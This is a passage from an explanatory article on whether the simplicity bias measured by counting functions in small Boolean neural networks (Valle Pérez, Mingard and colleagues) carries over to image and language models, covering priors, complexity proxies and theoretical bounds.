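# Does the simplicity bias measured in small Boolean networks hold for image and language models?

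## What did the experiments on small Boolean networks find?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These are its weights and biases, and they determine its output for each input. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error on small batches of the examples. A network generalises when it also gives correct outputs for inputs it wasn't trained on.

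Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples. Classical learning theory predicts that such models will fit chance details of their training examples and do badly on new ones, yet these networks often do well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without the usual precautions against overfitting, it labelled 100% of the training images and about 86% of the test images correctly. When they gave the training images random labels and repeated the procedure, the network again reached 100% on the training set, but its test score fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing.

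The network can therefore represent functions that only memorise the training data, and SGD can find them. When the labels are real, SGD finds functions that generalise much better. A preference among functions that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias. One proposal is that this bias is in the network itself before training, because most parameter settings may produce simple functions. The most direct evidence comes from networks small enough that researchers could draw parameters at random and count how often each function appeared. Whether the result holds for image and language models depends partly on what the researchers counted.

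### Functions, priors and complexity

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n binary inputs. With two inputs there are four possible strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a list of the outputs in that order describes the function completely. For example, the list 0110 is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Since each of the 2^n input strings can have either output, there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, which is 16 for two inputs and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, for seven.

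The parameter-function map takes a setting of the network's parameters to the function that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x1 and x2, that outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. Doubling both weights leaves every output as it was. If w1 and w2 come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, simple geometry gives the probability of each function:

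| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0000 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0111 | 1/4 |
| w1 positive, w2 negative, w1 larger in size | 0011 | 1/8 |
| w1 positive, w2 negative, w2 larger in size | 0010 | 1/8 |
| w1 negative, w2 positive, w2 larger in size | 0101 | 1/8 |
| w1 negative, w2 positive, w1 larger in size | 0100 | 1/8 |

The last column is the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f before it is trained on any data. If all 16 functions were equally likely, each would have probability 1/16. Here the constant function 0000 has probability 1/4, and ten functions, including "exclusive or", have probability zero because a single neuron of this kind cannot compute them.

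The table shows a small case of a theorem that Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019). For such a neuron with n inputs, the number of input strings that it maps to 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. Only one function maps no strings to 1, whereas a great many map about half of them to 1. Each lopsided function is therefore, on average, much more probable than each balanced one.

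Lopsidedness is only a crude kind of simplicity. A more general notion is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of 128 alternating digits has a short program ("print 01 sixty-four times"), while a record of 128 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experimenters use proxies for it.

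The main proxy for a function's complexity in the Boolean experiments is Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which is based on the number of distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds in a string. The experimenters write a function as its list of outputs, count the patterns reading forwards and backwards, take the average, and multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. With seven inputs the list has 128 digits, so the multiplier is 7. The alternating string 0101… breaks into three patterns (a 0, a 1, and one long repetition of what came before) and scores 21. The all-0 and all-1 strings score 7 by definition. The score depends somewhat on the order in which one lists the inputs, but the effect is negligible for a plain numerical order.

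The complexity prior, P(K), is the total prior probability of all functions whose measured complexity is K. Only the all-0 and all-1 functions have K = 7, so P(7) is the sum of their probabilities. At high K, the sum includes an enormous number of functions. P(f) and P(K) can therefore look quite different for the same network. Any particular complex function may be extremely improbable even though a random draw nearly always gives a complex function.

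### Counting functions with seven inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured P(f) by random sampling. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, one binary output and about 2,000 parameters. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The researchers checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. Then they drew parameters at random, recorded the resulting function, and repeated this up to 10^10 times.

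Some functions came up again and again, whereas 10^10 draws would almost certainly have produced no repeats if all functions had been equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted a version with no adjustable constants, P = 1/(r × ln 2^128), which gives the most common function about 1% of all draws and the second half that. Extended to the last rank, the curve implies that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude, though 10^10 draws can show only the top ten or so orders of magnitude. The results were very similar whether the random parameters came from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution.

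Every function with a high probability had a low LZ complexity. The highest probability found at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased, consistent with a bound that *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) had derived for a broad class of maps. The pattern was similar under other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function or its sensitivity to flipped inputs, so it does not depend on one compression algorithm.

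"Simplicity bias", the usual name for the finding, means that P(f) tends to be much higher for functions with short descriptions. The functions with high probability were simple, but some simple functions were rare. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give the example of a function of five inputs whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times. It has a very short description, yet it never appeared in 10^8 draws.

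In their 2018 paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues also connected the prior with learning. They trained the small network on target functions of varying complexity and found that the error on unseen inputs rose with the LZ complexity of the target. On truly random targets, the network did no better than a learner with no bias toward any function, and sometimes did worse. The error also rose with complexity among targets with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, so imbalance alone doesn't explain the effect. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training examples in this system, so they used a variant, advSGD, that trains more on the examples the network currently gets wrong.

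All of this evidence is correlational. The ReLU networks had a strong simplicity bias and generalised well on simple targets, but some other property of the networks could have caused the good performance. To rule that out, researchers could change the bias and see whether generalisation changes with it. This is hard with ReLUs because their prior barely changes with the size of the random weights.

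### Turning the bias down

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the 2023 preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to adjust the simplicity bias. They kept the seven binary inputs but used ten hidden layers of width 40 with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a deep tanh network, the strength of the bias depends on the weight scale (sigma_w), which is the standard deviation of the random initial weights. When the weight scale is small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When it is large, the layers drive them apart until the outputs for neighbouring inputs are nearly unrelated, which physicists call the chaotic regime. An appendix to the preprint shows that with infinitely many layers and infinitely large weights, the prior becomes uniform,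 meaning that every Boolean function is equally likely.

The team varied the weight scale from 1 to 8 and drew 10^8 sets of parameters at each setting. At scale 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network and to the Zipf curve. The simplicity bias weakened as the scale rose.

They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs for each target function, running advSGD until the network got all 64 right, and measured the error on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any 64 training labels, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average. On simple targets, networks at scale 1 did far better than that, and networks at scale 8 did significantly worse than those at scale 1. The gap narrowed as the targets grew more complex, and both did poorly on very complex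 targets. Training at scale 1 most often produced a function simpler than the target, while training at scale 8 typically produced one more complex.

These results are surprising because the prior at scale 8 still leans heavily towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times more probable at this scale than the average function. This figure is an extrapolation, because functions that rare are unlikely to appear in a sample of 10^8 draws. The average probability is 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), so a function 10^25 times more probable would turn up only about three times in 10^14 draws. But even if the estimate is off by several orders of magnitude, the bias is very large.

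The explanation lies in how many complex functions there are. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Going from K = 20 to K = 30 multiplies the number of functions by about a thousand. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), each of these functions is also about a thousand times less probable, and the two effects cancel:

P(K) ≈ (number of functions with complexity K) × (probability of each) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = constant.

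At weight scale 1, the team found that P(K), the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K, was nearly flat. A random network was therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Training data can then favor either simple or complex functions.

Suppose instead that the bias is slightly weaker, with P(f) falling as 2^(−αK) for some α below 1. P(K) then grows as 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.8, functions of complexity 120 are, as a group, about a million times more probable than functions of complexity 20. This roughly matches the result at scale 8, where complex functions have nearly all of the probability. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity has to be strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

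A further experiment supports the same conclusion. The team capped complexity and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded the cap, this time using 100 of the 128 inputs as training data. For networks at scale 1, raising the cap above the target's complexity hardly changed the error, since these networks seldom learned functions more complex than the target. For a learner with no bias, the error grew steadily as the cap rose. In 10^4 samples, all the solutions found by networks at scale 1 had a complexity of about 70 or less, while those found at scale 8 all had a complexity of about 70 or more.

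This is much better evidence than the 2018 correlation, because the architecture, training method and targets all stayed the same. The intervention is still not perfectly clean, since a larger weight scale changes where training starts and how signals travel through the layers, as well as the prior. The team partly addressed this by taking the P(K) they had measured without any training and multiplying it by a term for how closely functions of each complexity can match the target. The result predicted the main features of the distribution of complexities after training, at both weight scales and for training sets of different sizes. If the weight scale acted mainly through something other than the prior, this prediction should have failed.

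The scale-8 network is an artificial construction, and practitioners do not normally train in that regime, but it shows that simplicity bias depends on design choices. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a paper on how networks learn parity-type rules, mentions a 2025 design that goes further, using specialised activation functions to produce a bias towards complex functions.

### From the prior to an explanation of generalisation

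Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded from their counts that deep learning generalises because of this bias, and they made that claim the title of their paper. Suppose that training chose among the functions that fit the data in proportion to their prior probability. For a training set S, the probability of learning a function f that fits would be P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. The probability of learning any other function would be zero. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity, a fitting function of complexity 30 would be 2^70, or about 10^21, times as likely as one of complexity 100. The many functions that memorise the data would then do little harm to generalisation, because each would have such a low prior probability.

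*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a simple target function has a comparatively large prior probability, so even drawing parameters at random might take only a few attempts to fit the training set.

Mingard and colleagues offer the prior as an explanation for why networks with so much capacity generalise at all. They treat this as separate from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well. Their explanation therefore does not cover the tuning that occupies most practitioners, which improves performance by perhaps a few percentage points at a time.

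Even so, the explanation holds only if the prior favours simple functions, training roughly follows the prior, and the tasks people give to networks are simple in the same sense.

The seven-input experiments most directly support the premise about the prior, because the researchers could measure it by counting. They also show that the premise can fail, as it partly does at weight scale 8. It therefore applies to particular architectures and ways of drawing the initial weights, and a different architecture needs its own measurement. The choice of proxy for simplicity also matters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that several papers in this line of work measure simplicity with computable proxies for Kolmogorov complexity. A proxy that works on strings of 128 digits may have no obvious counterpart for photographs or sentences.

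The premise that SGD samples functions in proportion to P(f) does not follow from the prior. SGD moves step by step from a starting point, and nothing in its definition makes it sample this way. Valle Pérez and colleagues called the premise an informal assumption, offered some evidence for it from the seven-input network, and said that it needed much further work. The later match between predicted and observed complexities strengthens the case for the premise in small networks.

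The Boolean experiments could not test whether real tasks are simple, because the experimenters chose the targets. But the explanation depends on that premise. The no-free-lunch theorems state that, averaged over all possible targets, no learning method beats any other, so a bias towards simplicity that helps on simple targets must hurt on others. A short description also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a function well. The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in the input is even, takes one line to describe. But when Mingard and colleagues trained a network at weight scale 1 on 16 of the 32 possible five-input strings, it did worse on parity than random guessing. With seven inputs and 100 training examples, it learned the function well.

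Each premise needs its own test in image and language models, because confirming one is little evidence for the others. A large network's prior might favour simple functions as heavily as the one Valle Pérez and colleagues measured, and SGD might still lead the network to functions that are very improbable under that prior. Or training might follow the prior closely, but on a task whose solution is not simple in any sense that the prior favours.

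## Why can the measurement not be repeated on a large network?

The seven-input experiments relied on counting how often each function appeared and on listing all 128 of its outputs. Neither is possible with the inputs of an image or language model, so researchers have had to measure other quantities.

### How far counting reaches with seven inputs

A function with probability P(f) appears on average once in every 1/P(f) draws. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so an estimate accurate to about 10% needs around 100 appearances, or 100/P(f) draws. For a function with probability 10^(−20), that is 10^22 draws, which would take about 300 million years at a million networks per second.

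Counting also overstates the probability of rare functions. With N draws, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1/N, so a function that turns up once in 10^8 draws gets an estimate of 10^(−8) even if its true probability is far lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore left such functions out of their plots of probability against complexity.

The limit matters even with seven inputs. The Zipf curve that they fitted makes it possible to work out how much of the prior their largest sample covered. The following calculation is not in their paper. The curve is

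P(r) = 1/(128 ln 2 × r) ≈ 1/(88.7 × r),

where r is a function's rank. In 10^10 draws, the function of rank r should appear 10^10/(88.7 × r) times, which falls to one at a rank of about 1.1 × 10^8. About a hundred million functions should therefore appear at least once on average, out of 3.4 × 10^38. Their total probability is the sum of 1/(88.7 × r) over those ranks. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/R is close to ln R + 0.58, the sum is about 19.1/88.7, or 0.22.

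So 10^10 draws directly cover only about a fifth of the total probability. Nearly four fifths of the draws would produce a function that appears only once in the sample. Ten times as many draws would raise the coverage by only 2.6 percentage points, and covering half the probability would take about 10^21 draws.

The often quoted range of 39 orders of magnitude is therefore mostly an extrapolation, but it has some support. The curve's only constant, 128 ln 2, comes from the total number of functions, yet the curve matches the measured probabilities of the common functions. If the same law had stopped at a much lower rank, those functions would have been more probable than the curve predicts. But this argument supports only the total probability of the unseen functions, not how that probability is divided among them.

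In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues estimated the full range differently. They divided P(K) by the number of functions with complexity K, extrapolating both where their samples contained no functions. This gives an average probability at each complexity, which they call a crude approximation. They could sample the whole space only in smaller systems. With four inputs there are 65,536 functions, and their samples included functions much rarer than the average. With five inputs there are 4.3 billion, and 10^8 draws were slightly too few to show the rarest. P(f) is easier to measure in these smaller systems, but LZ complexity is less reliable because the strings have only 16 or 32 digits.

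### What happens as the inputs grow

Each extra binary input doubles the length of the output list and squares the number of possible functions. With 128 inputs, the list has 2^128 entries, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The number of possible functions is about 2^(3.4 × 10^38), which has about 10^38 digits. No computer could list all the outputs of even one such function, so nobody could calculate its LZ complexity.

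Even the most common function might never appear. For the single threshold neuron with n inputs, the constant function 0 has probability exactly 2^(−n), which is about 3 × 10^(−39) when n is 128. The table below applies the Zipf law to systems of different sizes. Only the row for seven inputs uses a curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues checked against counts. The other rows assume the law keeps the same form.

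| System | Outputs to list | Possible functions or labellings | Probability of the most common | Total probability covered by 10^10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 binary inputs | 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4.5% | about 90% |
| 7 binary inputs | 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1% | about 22% |
| 1,000 images, two classes | 1,000 | 2^1000, or 1.1 × 10^301 | 0.14% | about 2.5% |
| 128 binary inputs | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^(3.4 × 10^38) | 4 × 10^(−39) | almost none |

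The measurement would also mean something different on a large network. The seven-input network could express almost every possible function, so a strongly uneven prior was informative. No network of practical size could express almost every function of 128 inputs. A network with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) settings, so nearly all functions have a probability of exactly zero. Any such network would look enormously biased compared with a uniform choice among all functions. Every function it computes can also be described fairly briefly by giving the network's design and parameters, whereas a typical function of 128 inputs needs about 3.4 × 10^38 bits. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the network favours the simpler functions among those it can express.

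Image and language models have even more possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^470 possible inputs of just 100 tokens. For each input, the model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so its outputs don't form a string of 0s and 1s.

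### What researchers measure instead

Each substitute in the table makes a measurement feasible but changes what the result means. The critical sample ratio (CSR) is the share of data points with a differently classified point nearby.

| Used with seven inputs | Substitute | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole function | Its labels on a finite sample | Functions that differ only outside the sample count as one |
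| Counts of random draws | A Gaussian-process estimate | The probability is an approximate one for an infinitely wide network |
| Description length, through LZ complexity | CSR | The measure reflects boundaries between classes near the data |
| P(f) for each function | P(K) for each level of complexity | The result depends on how many functions share a level |
| Complexity of the function | Complexity of sequences that the network generates | The measure describes some outputs of the rule, not the rule itself |

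A labelling is the list of outputs that a network gives on a fixed, finite set of inputs. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) used labellings to compare trained networks with random ones. They fixed a training set and a test set, kept only networks that classified the whole training set correctly, and identified each network's function by its labels on the test set. They describe this as a coarse-graining of the functions on all possible images. The test set usually had 100 images in two classes, which allows 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) labellings.

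Even then, counting works only for small test sets. Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. If the labels on the two halves are nearly independent, the probability of a labelling of the whole set is roughly the product of the probabilities for each half. A labelling that takes 10^6 samples to measure on 100 images might then take 10^12 on 200. For a set of film reviews, the team trained on 45,000 examples but tested on only 50, and removed the most common words, so that some labellings would come up repeatedly. Direct counting is easiest on tasks where the networks generalise well, because their predictions agree more often.

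### What labels on natural images leave out

The probability of a labelling is the sum of P(f) over all functions f that give those labels, whatever their outputs on other inputs. A high total could come from one simple function with a high probability, or from a vast number of complex functions, each very improbable. We can't tell which from the labelling alone.

If a network puts all 1,000 photographs in a sample into class 0, it might compute the constant function, or its output might switch back and forth on images between the photographs. The labelling is the same in both cases. Even a much larger sample would leave almost all of the function unexamined, because natural photographs are a tiny part of the input space. Most of the 10^7398 possible CIFAR-10 images look like random coloured dots.

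The labels a network gives to a sample of photographs are a reasonable basis for studying ordinary generalisation, because accuracy on new photographs depends only on how the network labels photographs. They are much weaker evidence that the network computes a simple function over its whole input space, or that it will behave simply on inputs unlike those in the sample.

Complexity is also harder to define for labellings of photographs. The inputs to a Boolean function have a natural numerical order, but photographs do not. Shuffling the photographs changes the string of labels and may change its LZ complexity, even though the network is the same.

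### Estimating probabilities with a Gaussian process

The Gaussian-process approximation gives the probability of a labelling without counting. In a wide random network, each output is the sum of many small random contributions, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. As the width goes to infinity, the outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. For m inputs with outputs y = (y1, …, ym), the probability density is proportional to

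exp(−½ yᵀ C⁻¹ y),

where C is an m × m matrix holding the covariance of the outputs for every pair of inputs. A formula known as the kernel supplies these covariances from the inputs, the network's architecture, and the scales of its random weights and biases. For fully connected ReLU networks the kernel has a known exact form. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, a program can compute it efficiently.

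The network assigns class 1 when its output is positive and class 0 otherwise. The probability of a labelling is therefore the probability that every output has the required sign. For two images whose outputs have equal variance and correlation ρ, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). If ρ is 0, each of the four labellings has probability 0.25. If ρ is 0.9, the labellings 00 and 11 have probability 0.43 each, and 01 and 10 have probability 0.07 each.

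No comparable formula exists for 1,000 images, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used an algorithm called expectation propagation. It replaces the condition on each output's sign with a Gaussian factor, which is easier to combine with the rest of the calculation. For each image in turn, the algorithm temporarily restores the original condition, calculates the resulting mean and variance, and adjusts that image's factor to match them. It repeats this until the factors settle, then computes the probability from their product. The team also replaced the hard threshold at zero with a smooth S-shaped curve.

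The researchers could check the estimates against counts only on small samples. They took ten images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ten images have only 1,024 possible two-class labellings. They drew parameters 10^7 times for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. The frequencies of the labellings agreed very well with those from the Gaussian process, even though the network was far from infinitely wide. The estimates from expectation propagation also correlated with the counts but appeared to be too high.

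With 1,000 images, Mingard and colleagues could only compare expectation propagation with another approximation. The logarithms of the two estimates differed by less than about 10%. For a probability of 10^(−200), a 10% difference in the logarithm is a factor of 10^20 in the probability. The agreement is good enough to study variation over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but not to give accurate probabilities for individual labellings. In another check, on labellings of 100 test images, they estimated the sum of the probabilities of all labellings that fitted the training data as about 0.1, whereas the exact sum is 1.

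The method also requires researchers to supply the labellings. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained 250 of them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by drawing random parameters for a four-layer convolutional network. Random networks readily produce these labellings, so they reveal little about the many that such networks almost never produce. To get rarer ones, Mingard and colleagues started from the correct test labels and flipped a chosen number of them at random. This covers a much wider range of probabilities, but they note that it may miss some high-probability labellings.

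### How the critical sample ratio works

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, introduced CSR to estimate how densely the boundaries between classes lie around the data. They call an image x a critical sample if there is another image x′ such that

- no pixel value in x′ differs from that in x by more than a fixed amount r, and
- the network assigns x and x′ to different classes.

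CSR is the fraction of images in the dataset that are critical samples. It depends only on the network's predictions, so an image can be critical whether or not the network originally classified it correctly.

Checking every x′ is impossible, so Arpit and colleagues search for one that changes the predicted class. Starting from x, their algorithm repeatedly changes the pixels in a direction based on the network's gradient, adds random noise, and returns any pixel that has moved too far to within r of its original value. The noise helps where the gradient is zero and so gives no direction. The search ends when the predicted class changes or the algorithm reaches its step limit. Because the search can miss a suitable x′, the measured CSR may be lower than the true value.

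A constant function has a CSR of 0, as expected of a measure of complexity, but a function with a short description can still have a high CSR. For Boolean functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues count an input as critical if flipping one of its digits can change the output. The function that copies the last of its seven input digits has the output string 0101…, with an LZ complexity of 21, while the most complex strings score about 180. Yet flipping the last digit always changes the output, so every input is critical and CSR is 1, the highest possible value.

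Conversely, if the photographs in a sample are far apart compared with r, a network could give them random labels and still have no boundary within r of any of them. Its CSR would be 0, although the list of labels would have no short description. CSR therefore depends on r as well as on the network.

CSR still has some use despite these examples, because it correlated with LZ complexity and the other measures across the functions that random seven-input networks produced. But Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had made such comparisons on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used CSR for images because functions on those datasets have no intrinsic complexity measure that is easy to calculate.

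Plotting CSR against the probability of a labelling is also a problem, because the labels on 1,000 images don't determine CSR. CSR also depends on the network's predictions for slightly altered images, so two networks can have the same labelling and different CSRs. The plot therefore compares the probability of all the functions that produce a labelling with the complexity of only one of them.

### Grouping functions by complexity

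Measuring P(K) takes far fewer draws than measuring P(f), because many functions share the same complexity. A sample of 1,000 images has 2^1000 possible labellings but only 1,001 possible values of CSR. Mingard and colleagues (2025) could therefore estimate P(K) for 1,000 MNIST images from 2 × 10^4 random draws at each weight scale.

P(K) equals the number of functions with complexity K multiplied by their average probability, so finding that average requires an estimate of the number. With seven inputs, researchers can estimate it by generating random strings of 128 digits and measuring their complexity. There is no comparable list of functions on images to sample from. If random networks usually have a low CSR, they tend to place few boundaries near the data, but this doesn't show how much more probable each simple function is than each complex one.

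Comparing two networks avoids part of this problem. If both can express the same functions, dividing one P(K) by the other cancels the unknown number of functions at each K. The ratio then shows how a change in weight scale alters the average probability of functions at that complexity. The comparison can therefore show that one network has a stronger bias than another without measuring the absolute strength of either. It still covers only common levels of complexity, since 20,000 draws will usually miss any level with a probability much below 1 in 20,000.

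### Measuring generated sequences

For a language model, researchers can draw random parameters, let the network generate a sequence, and measure how well the sequence compresses. They can use LZ complexity again because tokens have a natural order. But the function gives a prediction for every possible context, and the sequence depends on only a few of those predictions. A network that behaves in complicated ways on most inputs might still repeat one token forever from a particular starting point.

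A simple rule can also generate a complex sequence. The digits of π come from a short program, but their LZ complexity is close to that of a random sequence. The measured complexity depends on how researchers choose each token, too. If a model gives every token the same probability in every context, its function is about as simple as possible. Sampling from those probabilities produces a sequence with almost no patterns to compress, while always choosing the first token in the vocabulary repeats that token throughout.

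## What reasons are there to expect the bias in larger networks?

Nobody can count the functions of an image or language model, so part of the case for simplicity bias in these models is theoretical. Researchers have used a general bound on probabilities, a comparison with infinitely wide networks, theorems that hold for any number of inputs, and an analogy with simplified models in physics. A network can have more units in each layer, more layers or more inputs, and an argument that covers one kind of growth may not cover the others.

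### A bound from algorithmic information theory

The most general argument is the bound that Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018. It applies to any fixed rule, or map, that turns settings into outputs. In a neural network, a setting is a choice of parameters and the output x is the function that the network then computes. If the settings are random, the probability of x approximately satisfies

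P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b),

where K(x) is the complexity of x, and a and b are constants for the map in question.

The derivation starts with a list of all the outputs and their probabilities, which anyone who has the map can, in principle, make by running it on every setting. A standard coding method then gives each output a code word of about log2(1/P(x)) bits. An output with probability 1/1,024, for example, gets a word of about 11 bits. The code word counts as a description of the output because anyone with the map can rebuild the list and look the word up. Rebuilding the list might take impossibly long, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length, not its running time. A probable output therefore has a short description, and an output whose shortest description is 100 bits can't have a probability much above 2^(−100).

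This description works only for someone who already has the map. Anyone else needs a description of the map as well, which adds negligible length if the map is simple. If the map is complicated, an output may be probable because of some detail of the map and still look random.

Dingle and colleagues built a map that was strongly biased, but not toward simple outputs. They filled a 32 × 32 grid with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 binary digits, and replaced each resulting number with 1 if it was at least zero and 0 otherwise. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. They then tried grids in which each row was a shifted copy of the one above, so the first row determined the whole grid. Simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was itself very simple.

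The constants a and b are the same for every output because they describe the map's outputs as a whole and the way researchers measure complexity. A proxy such as LZ complexity has its own scale, and a converts that scale into bits. The team estimates it as

a ≈ log2(number of possible outputs) / (highest complexity of any output).

The bound on the probability of a function with LZ complexity K is 2^(−aK − b). With seven binary inputs, there are 2^128 functions and the highest K is about 180, so a is about 128/180, or 0.7. The default estimate for b is 0. The bound is then about 3% for the all-0 function, which has K = 7, and the Zipf curve gives about 1% for the most common function. At K = 180, the bound is 2^(−128), which is the average probability of a function.

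### Does the bound apply to neural networks?

The derivation and its practical use require several conditions. Valle Pérez and colleagues went through them for neural networks:

| Condition on the map | Why it matters | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| It has a short description | Details of a complex map can make complex outputs probable | A short program can read the parameters, build the network and run it on every input |
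| It has many more settings than outputs | Otherwise probabilities can't vary much | This holds when the network has far more parameter settings than functions |
| It has many possible outputs | Small systems behave irregularly | Even small networks can compute a vast number of functions |
| It is nonlinear | Linear maps don't favour any output | The parameter-function map is nonlinear |
| It produces few pseudorandom outputs | Proxies mistake these for complex ones | This is the least understood condition, but no function with high LZ complexity had a high probability |

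The condition on the map's description becomes easier to satisfy as Boolean systems grow, because the length of the program that runs the network increases only with the logarithm of the number of inputs n, whereas a typical function of n inputs takes 2^n bits to describe. Dingle and colleagues saw a similar effect of size in RNA, a molecule whose folded shape depends on its sequence. Simplicity bias was clear for sequences of 55 units and much less clear for sequences of about ten. If neural networks behave in the same way, larger systems should follow the bound more closely than the seven-input system does.

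The argument is weaker for labels on photographs. A map from parameters to the labels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images has to include the images, because the labels can't be computed without them. Uncompressed, the images take up about 25 million bits, while a list of 1,000 two-class labels takes at most about 1,000, so the map is far more complex than its outputs. A probable labelling still has a short description for someone who has the photographs and the network's design. But the bound gives no reason to expect that the list of labels will compress well by itself, or that the network will have a low CSR. The bound applies more naturally to the function on all possible images, which nobody can measure.

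The bound also doesn't show that any bias exists. A uniform prior satisfies it, because each output then has the average probability and the bound never falls much below that average. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument gives only the form a bias will take if there is one. This limitation matters because the prior of the deep tanh networks can approach uniformity even though the networks remain nonlinear and the program that runs them stays short.

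The bound also does not distinguish a strong enough bias from one that is too weak. The tanh networks at weight scales 1 and 8 could both express all 2^128 functions, so the formula gives the same value of a for both, even though they generalised very differently on simple targets.

There is also no matching lower bound. A universal computer, one that can run any program, produces every output x with a probability of at least about 2^(−K(x)), because a random input may be the shortest program for x. This minimum isn't guaranteed for ordinary maps, so a simple output can be very rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that simple outputs with unexpectedly low probabilities tend to come from settings that are simpler than average. Such settings are scarce, which limits the total probability of these outputs. A random draw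 will therefore usually give an output whose probability is fairly close to the bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a network favours any particular simple function, including the one that solves a task.

In 2019, Mingard and colleagues noted that the only rigorous result concerns true Kolmogorov complexity at large values, and that nobody fully understands why the bound works so well with computable proxies in small systems. They also noted that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network. It may therefore miss differences between architectures that matter in practice. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) likewise states that researchers expect simplicity bias in a broad class of maps but lack a full account of which maps will show it.

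### Making the network wider

Valle Pérez and colleagues also argued that adding parameters should hardly change P(f) once a network can express every function. They reasoned that the Zipf curve depends only on the number of possible functions, which stays the same when the network grows. They also reasoned that the bound depends on the function's complexity, and that the network affects the bound only through a and b.

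Neither reason is conclusive. The Zipf curve gives the probability of each function by rank, but it doesn't identify which function has which rank. The bound gives only an upper limit. Full expressiveness doesn't fix the prior either, since changing only the weight scale in the tanh networks greatly altered P(f). The claim is more plausible if the architecture and weight scale stay the same and only the width changes.

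The best evidence for this narrower claim comes from infinitely wide networks. The close match on ten handwritten digits is one example, and Mingard and colleagues (2025) found another on the seven-input problem. They trained their small network to minimise the mean squared error, for which they could calculate the corresponding probabilities in an infinitely wide network exactly. The trained network and the calculation gave closely matching distributions over the functions that fit the training data. They concluded that network size "is not an important factor" in explaining why networks generalise at all.

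This comparison concerns the posterior, which is the probabilities of functions given the training data, so it doesn't directly test the prior for functions that the data ruled out. It also compares a small network trained by a variant of SGD with an infinitely wide one that follows Bayes' rule, so both width and training method differ. A close match is still good evidence, because the effects of these differences would have to be small or happen to cancel.

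However, both networks in the comparison had seven inputs. Making a network wider for the same inputs is a different matter from giving it more inputs, and full expressiveness soon becomes impossible as inputs are added. In their 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with l hidden layers can express every Boolean function of n inputs if each layer has

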